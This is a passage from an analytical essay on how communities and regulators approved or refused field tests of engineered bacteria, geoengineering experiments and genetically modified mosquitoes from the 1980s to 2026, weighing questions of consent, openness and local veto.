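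On appeal, the D.C. Circuit kept the ban on the Berkeley test but lifted the wider ban. Its main concern was that bacteria might travel beyond the field. The committee's minutes contained one sentence on this, copied almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. It said that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The court told NIH to evaluate seriously whether those cells could cause ecological disruption. NIH could not simply answer that the effects were unknown, because high uncertainty is one of the criteria for requiring a full statement.

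Judge MacKinnon, who concurred, thought the scientists were probably right that the test posed no risk. MacKinnon also thought that the documents would mainly calm a public easily frightened by new science, and that the foundation should have objected when NIH asked for comments. The majority replied that a notice in the *Federal Register* was never intended to shut out later objections. That is a good defense of a late objection from a farmer living beside the field, but a weak one when the objector is a professional campaign group.

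Both courts required a public record of NIH's reasoning, but neither required anyone's consent. After a thorough assessment, the test could have gone ahead even if everyone nearby objected. The rulings also did not cover private companies that took no NIH money.

### Monterey County refuses

One such company, Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS) of Oakland, hoped to sell ice-minus bacteria under the name Frostban. It needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because the law treats bacteria as pesticides when people use them to suppress other organisms. That November, EPA (1985) approved a test in which AGS would spray 8 trillion cells in ten litres of water onto 2,400 strawberry plants, on a 0.2-acre plot surrounded by 15 metres of bare soil. EPA concluded that very few cells would drift away and that they would have no competitive advantage on other plants. It lists comments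 from federal agencies, scientific advisers and the foundation's lawyer, but none from residents of Monterey County, where the plot was.

AGS had not consulted local officials either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. At a county hearing on January 27, 1986, the company offered to wait 30 days and move the plot. In February the county's elected supervisors voted unanimously to ban the test for 45 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Monterey County Supervisors Ban Altered Bacterium* quotes a resident who complained that EPA had judged the site remote without visiting it. County officials said there were homes within half a mile of the site.

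State regulators promptly threatened to sue. California generally forbids its counties to regulate pesticides, partly to spare farmers 58 different sets of rules. The county's lawyer answered that the bacteria were animals, which the county could control under land-use law, and that a duck that eats snails is still a duck even if someone calls it a pesticide. Steel argues that lawful research already has the community's permission, but here three levels of government disagreed about which of them could give it. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) that EPA's permit complied with federal pesticide law, but the ruling did not lift the county's ban.

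After the 45-day ban, news came out that AGS had injected the bacteria into about 50 fruit trees on the roof of its headquarters a year earlier, without EPA's approval. *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that one tree developed a canker, which AGS left out of its permit application. In March EPA suspended the permit and proposed a $20,000 fine, accusing AGS of knowingly falsifying the application. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, recorded in 1988 that EPA later reduced the fine to $13,000 and changed the charge to failing to give adequate details of the testing method. The same spring that EPA suspended the permit, the supervisors used their zoning powers to ban such experiments for a year.

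### Brentwood and Tulelake

AGS looked for a site in another county. EPA reissued the permit in February 1987, the Contra Costa County supervisors approved the test, and AGS chose a field outside Brentwood, a town of about 6,000 people. A state judge refused to stop the test, finding "no credible evidence" that it could cause harm. Vandals uprooted many of the plants a few hours before the test began.

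On April 24 an AGS scientist sprayed the plot in a white protective suit and respirator, which *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) calls "admitted over-drama" required by the state. The spraying took less than half an hour, while more than 60 of EPA's pumps sampled the air. No problems had appeared by the end of the test, and treated plants taken back to the laboratory survived temperatures several degrees colder than untreated ones. The test was better evidence that Frostban worked than that it was safe to use widely, because a plot the size of two tennis courts can't reveal much about effects that are rare or appear only over large areas.

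The Berkeley scientists had meanwhile spent a year arguing with people around Tulelake, a farming town near the Oregon border. The EPA approved their test in May 1986, saying it posed minimal risk. Opponents gathered 450 signatures, and Modoc County's supervisors passed a nonbinding resolution against the test. In August a judge halted it two days before it was due to start, and the university gave up for the year.

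Many of the objections concerned the market. The Modoc supervisors argued that public fear could hurt sales of local crops, and at a hearing in January 1987 a farmers' representative complained of being made a guinea pig for research that would not benefit the area. The concern about sales holds even if the bacteria are harmless, because a grower loses as much when buyers wrongly believe the potatoes are tainted as when they really are. On Hansson's individual weighing, the field test is unacceptable for such a grower unless a later product would also protect their own crop.

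Lindow planted the treated potatoes on April 29, 1987, five days after the Brentwood test. On May 26 vandals pulled up about half the plants, and the environmental group Earth First! claimed responsibility. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the raid disrupted the study of crop yields but not of how well the bacteria established themselves. Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014) reports that the scientists replanted and kept watch at night from a van until vandals slashed its tyres.

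### Risk, secrecy or lack of a say

Local refusals did not seem to track experts' estimates of risk. Ice-minus met opposition even though the Berkeley scientists had only removed a gene, and Baskin reports that almost everyone considered frost-retarding bacteria harmless. Residents did seem more wary of organisms that could spread than of those that stay put. Engineered tobacco plants went into a field in Middleton, Wisconsin, in May 1986 with little protest, and Rifkin's foundation did not fight that test, partly because plants are easier to contain. But the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, unanimously opposed Monsanto's plan to test an insecticide-producing bacterium there.

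People may also have objected more to not knowing the size of the risk than to the risk itself. In a national survey of 1,273 adults for the Office of Technology Assessment in November 1986, 55% said they would approve an organism that greatly raised farm production despite a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing some local species. Only 45% would approve if the risk was "unknown, but very remote". Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024), which reprints a report from the 1980s, attributes much of the public's suspicion to regulators' apparent confusion.

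AGS's secrecy explains less of Monterey's opposition than the company's record would suggest. Monterey passed its first ban before news of the rooftop test came out, so the test cannot have caused that ban, though it probably made the year-long ban easier to pass. But AGS had never announced the date of the field test, and residents had good reason to resent hearing so late about a plot near their homes.

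The best evidence that having a say matters comes from Pepin County, Wisconsin, where BioTechnica proposed to release live engineered bacteria on alfalfa. Its staff met residents and gave them a brochure answering 21 questions, and little opposition to the test appeared at a public hearing in July 1987. The comparison with Monterey is imperfect, because few people lived near the Wisconsin site and farmers already used unmodified versions of the bacteria on most US alfalfa. Tulelake also had public meetings, but opposition continued there. In the national survey, only 5% thought that voters or community groups should decide whether companies could use engineered organisms on a large scale, while 37% preferred a government agency. People who are content to leave national policy to an agency may still want to be consulted about a test near their homes.

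Monterey's first refusal therefore looks mostly like a response to being left out and to a risk that nobody had explained locally. The opposition at Tulelake looks more like a defence of farm incomes. This reading is tentative because the cases are few and differ in many ways. It is clearer that Monterey could refuse the use of its own land, while Modoc County could only object. AGS ran its test about fourteen months after Monterey's refusal, in a county that had agreed, but the Berkeley scientists planted their potatoes near Tulelake despite the objections.

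## Ocean and atmospheric experiments, 2009–2026: approval points and cancellations

Monterey County could refuse the ice-minus test because it controlled the use of its land. No local body has that power on the high seas, and it is unclear who has it in the upper atmosphere. Much of the research on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the environment to counter climate change, would take place in these two areas. Most geoengineering tests have been small, and reviewers have usually found them physically harmless, but many people objected to them because of the technology they might lead to.

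### LOHAFEX: suspended at sea, then allowed

In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* was heading for the Scotia Sea, east of Argentina, with 48 scientists and 20 tonnes of iron sulphate on board. The Indo-German team planned to spread the iron over 300 square kilometres of ocean to make algae bloom, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended* (2009). Algae absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and some of the carbon sinks when they die, so fertilising the sea might slow global warming.

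Campaigners said the LOHAFEX experiment broke an international agreement. In 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had agreed to hold off on ocean fertilisation, except for small scientific studies in coastal waters. At the request of Germany's Environment Ministry, the research minister suspended the experiment a few days before the ship was due to arrive and asked for independent reviews.

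The reviews took about two weeks and found no breach of environmental standards or international law, according to *Polarstern expedition "LOHAFEX" can be conducted* (2009), a press release from the Alfred Wegener Institute, which ran the ship. The legal question was closer than the press release suggests. The campaign group ETC Group reports in *LOHAFEX Update* (2009) that the researchers counted the site as coastal because some of its plankton species also live near coasts. The group points out that much of the open ocean would be coastal on that reading. The research minister let the experiment go ahead, although the Environment Ministry still opposed it and international bodies were due to discuss the subject within weeks.

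Karin Lochte, the institute's director, said the remaining conflict was political and that a research institute could not solve it. She also denied that LOHAFEX was a test of geoengineering, but hoped it would help politicians decide whether fertilisation could protect the climate. These positions are compatible, but her hope explains why her denial did not reassure opponents.

The algae fixed only small amounts of carbon dioxide. The result dampened hopes for the technique, according to a release carried that March by the German science news service idw (2009). This is some evidence against the worry that testing a technology inevitably advances it, though nobody could have counted on the result beforehand.

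### SPICE and its stage gate

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British research project funded in 2010, studied whether people could do something similar with a hose held up by a balloon. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but engineers also planned an outdoor trial at one-twentieth scale. They would pump 150 litres of water, about two bathfuls, one kilometre up over a deserted field to see how the balloon and its tether moved in the wind.

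The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), put a stage gate in front of the trial. A stage gate is a decision point at which reviewers may let a project proceed, send it back or stop it. An independent panel judged the plan against five criteria:

1. The team has identified the risks of the trial and can keep them acceptable.
2. The trial complies with the relevant regulations.
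3. The team has explained clearly what the project is and what it is for.
4. The team has described the possible uses and effects of the technology and arranged to keep them under review.
5. The team has found ways to learn what the public and interested groups think.

In June 2011, the panel found that the plan met the first two criteria. For the other three, it wanted a communication plan, a study of the wider risks and ethical questions, and talks with interested groups. The funders then postponed the team's trial planned for that autumn, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*.

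The first two criteria are about the trial, which involved a balloon and water, and the last three are about a technology that might one day change the weather for everyone. People can easily judge the two differently. In discussion groups researchers held at the time, almost all participants would have let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. A panel that asked only about safety would have missed most of what worried them.

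The team cancelled the trial in May 2012. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Matt Watson, the project's lead scientist, gave three reasons, including the lack of international rules for such research and his personal view that even a harmless demonstration was premature. Many colleagues disagreed with that view. Some argued that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere, so the hose would hardly be what made the technology possible.

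Watson's second reason was a patent application. Somebody had filed it before the project was proposed, it described the delivery technology, and the team learned the details only a year into the project. Watson said this had caused many members significant discomfort, because the team had promised not to profit from its results and to work for the greater good, in line with the Oxford Principles. A group of British academics had drafted these principles in 2009. They ask

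- governments to regulate geoengineering as a public good,
- decision-makers to let the public take part,
- researchers to disclose their work and publish the results,
- independent bodies to assess the effects, and
- everyone to have rules in place before using the technology.

Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, replied that patents are normal in engineering and that any income would go to charity. He was more afraid that oil companies would get the patents first. People who are told that a test serves the public can reasonably want to know early who would own the rights to the hose, although a patent does not by itself break the principles.

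The third reason was that resolving the first two would delay the trial until its results came too late to help the project. Postponing it again therefore amounted to cancelling it.

The stage gate for SPICE seems to have worked mainly by delay, and the reviewers seem never to have decided against the trial. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a statement that a university submitted to show the impact of its research, says that applying a framework for responsible innovation to SPICE resulted in the withdrawal. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, told the Science Media Centre that the team never cleared the gate, which was reason enough to postpone. Hunt said that EPSRC had taken a very long time and the team had "had enough of waiting". The lack of a deadline is a weakness, because it means a gate can end a project without anyone having to defend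 a refusal. But the delay also gave the team time to find out about the patent. If the balloon had flown in autumn 2011, the argument over ownership might have come afterwards.

The gate also depended on EPSRC's control of the funding. Hunt explained that the team could not spend EPSRC's money on something EPSRC had told it not to do. A company spending its own money would not have that reason to wait.

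### SCoPEx and a flight that would have released nothing

Researchers at Harvard University planned to go further than SPICE by releasing particles. Their Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have used a high-altitude balloon to release small amounts of calcium carbonate, sulphates or other materials, and instruments to measure how the particles behaved. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* describes it as among the first proposals for a field experiment of this kind.

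The balloon had to carry 600 kilograms to an altitude of about 20 kilometres and move under its own power, and nobody had flown this platform before. The Keutsch Group, which ran the project, therefore planned an equipment flight for June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The group said the flight would test the winch, propellers, power, navigation and communications. It would carry no particles and no system for releasing them. The group estimated that more than 300 stratospheric balloons flew in 2019 alone, so this flight would have been physically routine.

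The team chose Sweden for practical reasons. An American balloon company had dropped out, the Swedish Space Corporation was free that summer, and wind records suggested the equipment would land where very few people live. Kiruna is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia who fish, hunt and herd reindeer. A thinly populated landing zone reduces the chance of hitting someone, but the people who use the land may still expect to be asked. The EPA had made a similar mistake when it judged the Monterey plot remote.

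An independent advisory committee was reviewing the project, and the team promised not to fly until the committee had made a formal recommendation to Harvard's management. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, a former chair recalls starting from scratch. The committee's framework covered finances, scientific and technical merit, legal questions and engagement with society. The team asked for a decision on the Swedish flight by February 15, 2021, four months before the planned launch.

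The team had not contacted the Saami Council, which promotes Saami rights and culture across the four countries. The council heard about the flight in an email from other Indigenous groups. In early 2021 it wrote to the research team, the launch site and the Swedish government to object. The committee then recommended suspending equipment flights in Sweden until it could base its advice on broad public engagement there, including with Indigenous people, and the team agreed.

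That engagement never took place. In August 2023 the researchers said they intended to suspend the experiment, and in March 2024 Harvard said that Frank Keutsch, the principal investigator, was no longer pursuing it. Keutsch said it was time to focus on other research. SCoPEx ended without releasing any particles.

### Objecting to the process and objecting to the technology

The Saami Council objected to Harvard's lack of dialogue with the Saami, but its letter began with objections to solar geoengineering itself, according to The Arctic Institute's *Sámi Council Resistance to SCoPEX Highlights the Complex Questions Surrounding Geoengineering* (2021). The Council warned that temperatures could jump if countries relied on particles to keep the planet cool and then suddenly stopped, and that the technology might give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

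In C2G's *An interview with Åsa Larsson Blind* (2022), Larsson Blind, the Council's vice-president, said the Council opposed the flight because it was part of developing a technology that, in the Council's view, treats humans as masters of nature and does not address the causes of climate change. She had not understood the experiment to threaten the local environment, and said this was not why the Council opposed it. When the interviewer asked what a more inclusive process would have looked like, she said she wanted Indigenous peoples to participate fully in international discussions about such technologies, rather than asking for an earlier letter from Harvard.

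Consulting people sooner and taking their answers seriously can remedy an objection to the process, but it cannot resolve an objection to the technology unless somebody changes their mind. When the project ended, the Saami Council welcomed the decision, repeated that efforts should go into cutting emissions, and asked for more inclusive decisions. Earlier contact therefore seems unlikely to have saved the Swedish flight. More likely, the team would have been turned down sooner and spent less on the plan.

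Formally, the committee gave advice and Harvard's researchers followed it, though C2G says the Council effectively stopped the experiment. Larsson Blind argued that the Saami should be heard about the technology, but she did not claim a special veto. She said the Council had spoken up because the Saami would also be affected, not because they would be affected more than others. When the interviewer asked how to balance Saami concerns against the needs of people in tropical countries, she answered that all the peoples concerned should be part of the decision.

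Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) might support a stronger claim. Aaron Cooper, a legal scholar who wrote the Arctic Institute's commentary, points out that FPIC has a broad basis in international law but no universal standard for applying it. Some treat it as a duty to consult, which can be reduced to providing information as a formality, while others treat it as a partial transfer of power. Cooper cites the Storheia wind farm in Norway, which went ahead despite objections and harmed reindeer herding. On either reading, FPIC applies more readily to a balloon landing on grazing land than to a theory about the global climate. The Council could have had a good claim to refuse the landing but only a claim to be heard about the rest.

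### Alameda stops a sprayer

In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying tiny sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They work on marine cloud brightening, a proposed way to make clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight by using salt to give them more and smaller droplets. In Alameda they studied only the spray and did not try to change any clouds.

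Mayor Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft first learned of the test from a New York Times article, according to a commentary published by SRM360, a website about this kind of research. The city told the researchers to stop while it investigated, and said the test broke the museum's lease with the city. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk to people nearby, but the council voted in June to end the spraying.

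The health finding makes it hard to explain the vote as a response to danger. The former chair of the SCoPEx committee respects the council's decision and attributes it partly to the lack of a genuine and transparent process. The SRM360 commentary adds that a small group had discussed plans for something larger than the Alameda test, and these plans became public later. The council did not know about them, so they cannot explain its vote, but its suspicion that the sprayer was a first step turned out to be reasonable.

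Alameda's position was much like Monterey's in 1986. Regardless of its councillors' views on cloud research, nobody had asked the city about the test, which was taking place on a ship berthed on the city's terms.

### ARIA's rules and the Arctic ice test

In spring 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, announced £56.8 million for 22 projects on cooling the climate. Watson, who had led SPICE, now runs one of these projects, which flies monitoring drones through volcanic eruptions. ARIA lists five outdoor experiments. One thickens Arctic sea ice, two spray seawater to brighten clouds, and one tests whether electric charge can also brighten them. The fifth would use a balloon to expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back.

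ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* requires that every experiment be limited in size, release nothing toxic, and have effects that disappear within 24 hours or are fully reversible. Every team also signs a pledge to publish its data and let anyone use its patents for research. These commitments address much of what went wrong inside SPICE.

To get approval, the team first identifies the communities that might be affected and contacts them, before anyone has agreed on a site. ARIA pays for discussions with them and puts the experiment on hold if local support is insufficient. Independent environmental and legal assessments follow. The community can comment on these assessments and help design the experiment. An oversight committee of outside experts then reviews the plan and may recommend against funding it. ARIA's chief executive, who answers to Parliament, makes the final decision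 and must explain any departure from the committee's advice. Committee members can criticise the decision in public.

These rules give communities more influence than SPICE or SCoPEx did, but not a clear veto. ARIA does not say how much local support is sufficient, and it judges this for research that it funds itself.

The sea-ice project is the first real trial of the system. In Nunavut, in northern Canada, a team led by the University of Cambridge pumps seawater onto winter ice, where it freezes, to see whether thicker ice melts more slowly in summer. The ice lasts longer than 24 hours, so the project has to qualify as reversible.

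In a letter of December 9, 2025, the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval with conditions. It wanted ARIA to make its "best effort" to obtain free, prior and informed consent from the communities near the sites and from two wider Inuit organisations, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami. The test was small, but the groups running it openly hoped to use the method on a large scale. The committee suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the test if consent did not come in time.

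Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, replied nine days later. ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025) records that he approved the funding and was satisfied that the two host communities, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, had given free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Staff were to try hard to consult the wider organisations before the experiments started and to build consent "over time". The experiments were due to begin in January, which left at most a few weeks, including Christmas, for consultation beforehand.

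Gur had turned a request for prior consent into a duty to consult first and seek consent later. This is defensible for the test itself, because thicker ice near Cambridge Bay hardly affects Inuit in Greenland, and the people it does affect had agreed. But the committee was thinking about what might follow the test, and the delay matters more for that. Consent sought after several seasons of successful tests is no longer prior, and it will be harder to refuse.

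The evidence of local consent is fairly good. The committee's file included a presentation to a hunters' and trappers' organisation in winter 2023, well before ARIA announced its funding, and a letter of support from November 2025. But the committee had to ask the teams to write down how residents could withdraw consent and how the teams would handle dissent, including from Elders. It would have been better to settle this before asking for agreement. Mongabay's *In the Canadian Arctic an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice* (2026) reports that many community members speak well of the project, but the one it quotes, Kyle Weese, works with the project as a guide.

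A group of scientists published a review in 2025 opposing geoengineering in polar regions, according to Mongabay. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, quotes the Inuit Circumpolar Council's warning that a rush for rapid solutions could reproduce "exploitative colonial dynamics".

The team completed its first year of testing in 2026. Linternaute's *Regeler l'Arctique pour sauver la planète* (2026) reported in late November that the project had thickened the ice by 50 centimetres and was about to resume. ARIA's other experiments have moved more slowly. In an April update, Symes's *Exploring Climate Cooling* (2026) reported that a cloud-brightening team at the Great Barrier Reef was continuing work that began before ARIA's funding. The remaining three were still looking for sites, and none had a confirmed location in the UK.

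### Does openness get tests cancelled?

David Keith, one of SCoPEx's lead investigators, said of the Swedish flight that if the researchers did it again, "we won't be open in the same way". The former committee chair, who quotes him on Legal Planet, fears that others will do the same and that research will continue out of public view.

Keith has a point, since the Saami Council could object only because the team had published its plans. If Harvard had booked the balloon without announcing it, as one more among several hundred that year, probably nobody outside the project would have noticed. SPICE also told the press about its trial before clearing the stage gate, and the trial never took place.

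The other cases fit the claim less well.

| Test | How outsiders learned of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LOHAFEX, 2009 | Controversy grew while the ship was on its way | Germany suspended it, then let it finish |
| SPICE, 2011–2012 | The team briefed the press before clearing the gate | Funders postponed it and the team cancelled |
| SCoPEx flight, 2021 | The team published its plan, but the Saami Council heard through other groups | The team suspended it and later ended the project |
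| Alameda, 2024 | The mayor read about it in a newspaper | The city council stopped it |
| Arctic ice, 2026 | Researchers had been talking to a host community since at least 2023 | It went ahead |

Alameda is the clearest counterexample, since its researchers told the city nothing beforehand and lost their site within about two months. Another is Make Sunsets, a company that began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022. Scientific American reports that it halted its operations there after the government said it would ban geoengineering. The table can't settle whether secrecy works, though, because it leaves out tests that stayed secret, and secrecy may have worked for those.

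Much of the disagreement comes from using "open" in two senses. Anyone could read SCoPEx's website, but what matters to a host is hearing about a plan from the people behind it while they can still change it, and SCoPEx was much less open in that sense. The committee's former chair writes that SCoPEx had been under way for several years, at least as an idea, before the committee existed. The committee therefore could not influence the early choices, and to outsiders it looked like an afterthought, or even a device for justifying the project. The researchers and the committee also struggled over which of them should lead the engagement.

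Sikina Jinnah and other committee members published their own analysis in *Science* in August 2024. The former chair writes on Legal Planet that it describes the tensions in the committee's work and recommends how to govern future research. In its final report, according to Scientific American, the committee asks researchers to begin engagement as early as possible, include social scientists, avoid assuming what a community will worry about, and plan how to respond. The advice about assumptions could have helped the Harvard team, which stressed that the flight would release nothing when the Council's main worry was where the research was heading.

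The Arctic ice test only weakly supports the case for early contact. Thickening ice is less frightening than dimming the sun, and people in Cambridge Bay travel and hunt on the ice, so they could benefit if the method works. A solar geoengineering team that spent three years visiting Kiruna might still have been refused.

Late disclosure therefore explains Alameda well but SCoPEx only in part. Openness probably does make cancellation more likely when people would refuse a test if they understood it. Their permission matters most for those tests, so the risk of cancellation is a better reason to ask early, before a team has booked a balloon and has a launch date to defend, than to withhold information.

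## Engineered mosquitoes and gene drives, 2009–2026: staged release and community authorization

In 2009 the British company Oxitec and the Cayman Islands' Mosquito Research and Control Unit began releasing genetically modified mosquitoes on Grand Cayman, the first known release of such insects. Most people abroad heard about it only a year later. Unlike the Saami Council, which learned of Harvard's balloon in time to object, Oxitec's critics found out after the first mosquitoes had died.

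The insects were male *Aedes aegypti*, a species in which only the females bite and spread dengue. Each carried a gene that kills the male's offspring as larvae unless they get tetracycline, an antibiotic that technicians supply in the laboratory. If enough of these males mate with wild females, the next generation shrinks, and the gene largely dies out with the larvae that inherit it.

Oxitec increased the size of its releases in steps. Scientific American's *Genetically Modified Mosquitos Mate with the Locals* describes an early trial in which researchers released about 18,000 modified males, roughly 16% of the males in the area. A few weeks later, 9.6% of the larvae carried the new gene, which suggests the modified males mated a little over half as successfully as wild ones. According to the US health policy organisation KFF, the researchers released 3.3 million more between May and October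 2010, and the wild population in the target area fell by about 80%.

### What people on Grand Cayman knew

GeneWatch, a British campaign group, accused scientists of using an overseas territory "as a private lab" without consulting the public, according to Cayman News Service's *Cayman mosquito release was act of "colonialism"*. The mosquito unit and the company disagreed. In *GM mosquito wild release takes campaigners by surprise* (2010), Angela Harris, a researcher at the unit, said there had been a newspaper article and a public consultation, and that the unit had analysed the risks as if a draft biosafety law were already in force. Luke Alphey, Oxitec's research director, said the company had done a lot of engagement work on the islands but had not wanted to publicise the trial until it had results. Cayman News Service's *GM mosquito release not transparent, say scientists* also mentions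 a government television programme and some notification in the district.

Residents could therefore have known about a release, but they could hardly have checked whether it was safe. In *Scientific Standards and the Regulation of Genetically Modified Insects*, Reeves, Denton and colleagues (2012) report that they searched the Cayman government's web pages in 2010 and found no regulatory documents on the trial. A risk analysis with no named authors appeared on the UK Parliament's website in January 2011, more than a year after the releases began. The islands had no law in force on releasing modified organisms.

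Alphey also said that Oxitec had obtained "prior informed consent", by which he meant the agreement of the Cayman government. A government can give that consent without asking any residents. John Marshall, a researcher at Imperial College London, thought Oxitec had done everything it needed to, because the mosquitoes would not spread to other countries. This is a good answer to foreign campaigners, but it is less convincing for people in the release area. When Oxitec returned in 2016 for a full-scale release in another district, local people took legal action that delayed the release but did not stop it, according to GMWatch's *Cayman's research unit to stop releasing GM mosquitoes*.

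### Two votes in Florida

Oxitec also wanted to release its mosquitoes in the Florida Keys, where dengue had broken out in 2009. The Key West City Commission objected in 2012, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues surveyed Key West for *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified "Sterile" Mosquitoes, Key West* (2015) and found that only half of the community knew about the proposal despite outreach and press coverage. Half of those, or about a quarter of the community, supported it.

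The company then chose Key Haven, a small community about a mile east of Key West, and planned to release three million males there. In August 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that the trial would have no significant environmental impact. In a non-binding referendum that November, Key Haven voters rejected the trial by 419 to 224 (65% to 35%) (Roen, *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*). Voters in Monroe County, which covers the Keys, approved it by 23,218 to 16,912 (58% to 42%).

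The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District, a local agency with an elected board of five, had authority over the decision. KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016) reports that the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety but expected the board to find another site. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports that the board approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two. The trial moved elsewhere in the Keys.

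Voters across the county had a good claim to decide whether the district should try the method, because they elect its board and would benefit if the method worked. They had a much weaker claim to choose Key Haven as the site. The question quoted in CBS Miami's *GMO Mosquito Release Favored In The Florida Keys* referred to a trial "in Monroe County" and did not name a site, so a voter at the far end of the Keys could say yes without expecting any modified mosquitoes at home. Key Haven cast 643 votes, equal to 1.6% of the county's total, so even a unanimous vote against the trial there would barely have changed the county's result.

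But if Key Haven may refuse a trial, it is hard to explain why one street in Key Haven may not. The 224 residents who wanted the trial lost it because of their neighbours. Letting each household refuse would again require unanimity, and almost any large trial would fail. Key Haven was an unusually good unit for the decision because seawater and the main highway isolate its mosquitoes, so the people who voted there were nearly the same people the trial would have exposed. Oxitec liked the site because of that isolation.

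The best reading seems to be that the county could approve the programme and Key Haven could refuse the site. This is roughly what happened, though the board was free to ignore both votes. An online petition against the trial is harder to weigh because most of its more than 168,000 signatures must have come from outside the Keys, where only about 75,000 people live. Those signers deserved to be heard, but their numbers should not have overridden the residents' votes.

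Moving the trial solved the problem in Key Haven but raised it again at the new sites. Oxitec had also changed its mosquito by the time it got federal, state and local permits in 2020. The first version killed nearly all offspring. Rosen's *Mosquitoes are a choice* describes the new version, which kills only female offspring, while males survive and pass the gene on for a few generations before it disappears. The 2016 vote was weak evidence that residents agreed to the mosquitoes that emerged in May 2021, because it was more than four years old and voters had considered a gene that would persist for less time.

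The district and Oxitec placed boxes of mosquito eggs on private property with the owner's permission, according to the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District - Oxitec Mosquito Project's *Fact Sheet* (2021). Owners could refuse a box, but they could not refuse mosquitoes that flew in from a neighbor's property. In March 2022, EPA extended and expanded the testing (EPA, 2022). The partners finished a second season that year and planned a third for 2023.

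Rosen, writing in September 2026, complains that the technology has spent fifteen years in regulatory limbo in the United States while dengue has returned. Delay harms the people who catch dengue, and they did not consent to it either. But Key Haven's refusal explains little of the delay, since the board found another site almost at once. Oxitec blamed the delay on the project's transfer from one federal agency to another.

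### The four phases

In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) summarises its four phases. The framework stages the release, so that each phase exposes more people and more of the environment than the one before.

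| Phase | Scale and confinement | What researchers study | What must happen before the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratories and insectaries (buildings for rearing insects), with physical barriers | Whether the mosquitoes work as intended and are safe | A safety evaluation, which James and colleagues treat as a major decision point |
| 2 | Small field trials behind physical barriers, ecological barriers or both | How the mosquitoes behave in natural conditions and affect other mosquitoes | Satisfactory results from the confined tests |
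| 3 | A series of open releases, growing in size, length and complexity | Performance in different seasons and at different levels of disease; in larger trials, infection and illness in people | Successful trials and a decision by national authorities |
| 4 | Routine use, without confinement | Continuing effectiveness, and safety in varied conditions | No further phase, but monitoring continues |

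An ecological barrier is, for example, the water around an island or a climate in which the species cannot survive. Researchers mostly count mosquitoes in Phase 2 and wait until Phase 3 to test whether fewer people fall ill, because a trial small enough to confine is usually too small to show this.

Regulators and ethics committees must also approve the work as it advances, and James and colleagues add that the work needs social acceptance. Researchers can define a safety criterion in advance, such as a maximum number of surviving offspring, but they rarely define acceptance so precisely. A rule requiring a majority at the release site would have stopped the Key Haven trial, while one requiring a countywide majority would have allowed it.

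### Agreement from a community, consent from a few

WHO asks for up to three kinds of permission: informed consent from individuals where relevant, community authorization, and government approval. It does not require everyone's individual consent, partly because people who merely live near a release do not meet its definition of a research subject, which Singh reports uses the same four criteria as Kolopack and colleagues. A second, practical reason is that exposure is shared, so requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto.

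The argument that residents are not research subjects by definition is weaker than the practical one. A resident who dislikes the mosquitoes has the same complaint whether or not an ethics committee would call them a subject. The practical argument explains why individual consent would be unworkable, but it doesn't show that the people who decide instead have the standing to do so.

Researchers still need individual consent when they collect data from people, whether by taking blood to count malaria infections or by conducting a survey. Mosquito traps are a less obvious case because researchers may record nothing about the people in a household, but a trap's precise location still identifies the household. WHO therefore recommends asking the head of the household, or someone the head chooses, for consent. Since the risk is very low, an ethics committee may accept spoken consent or waive the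 requirement.

Asking only the head of a household is convenient, but it leaves out the other people who sleep in the house. Singh traces the practice to the Roman *paterfamilias*, the oldest man in a family, who decided for everyone in it. It may be adequate for placing a trap in the yard, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the women of a village want a mosquito release.

Community authorization applies to everyone else. WHO says people at the trial site should have ways to "give or withhold agreement" and to set conditions for the research to continue. Researchers should find the people affected, ask about and respond to their concerns, and reach some form of agreement with them on whether the trial should go ahead. Researchers owe less to interested third parties elsewhere and don't have to seek them out in the same way.

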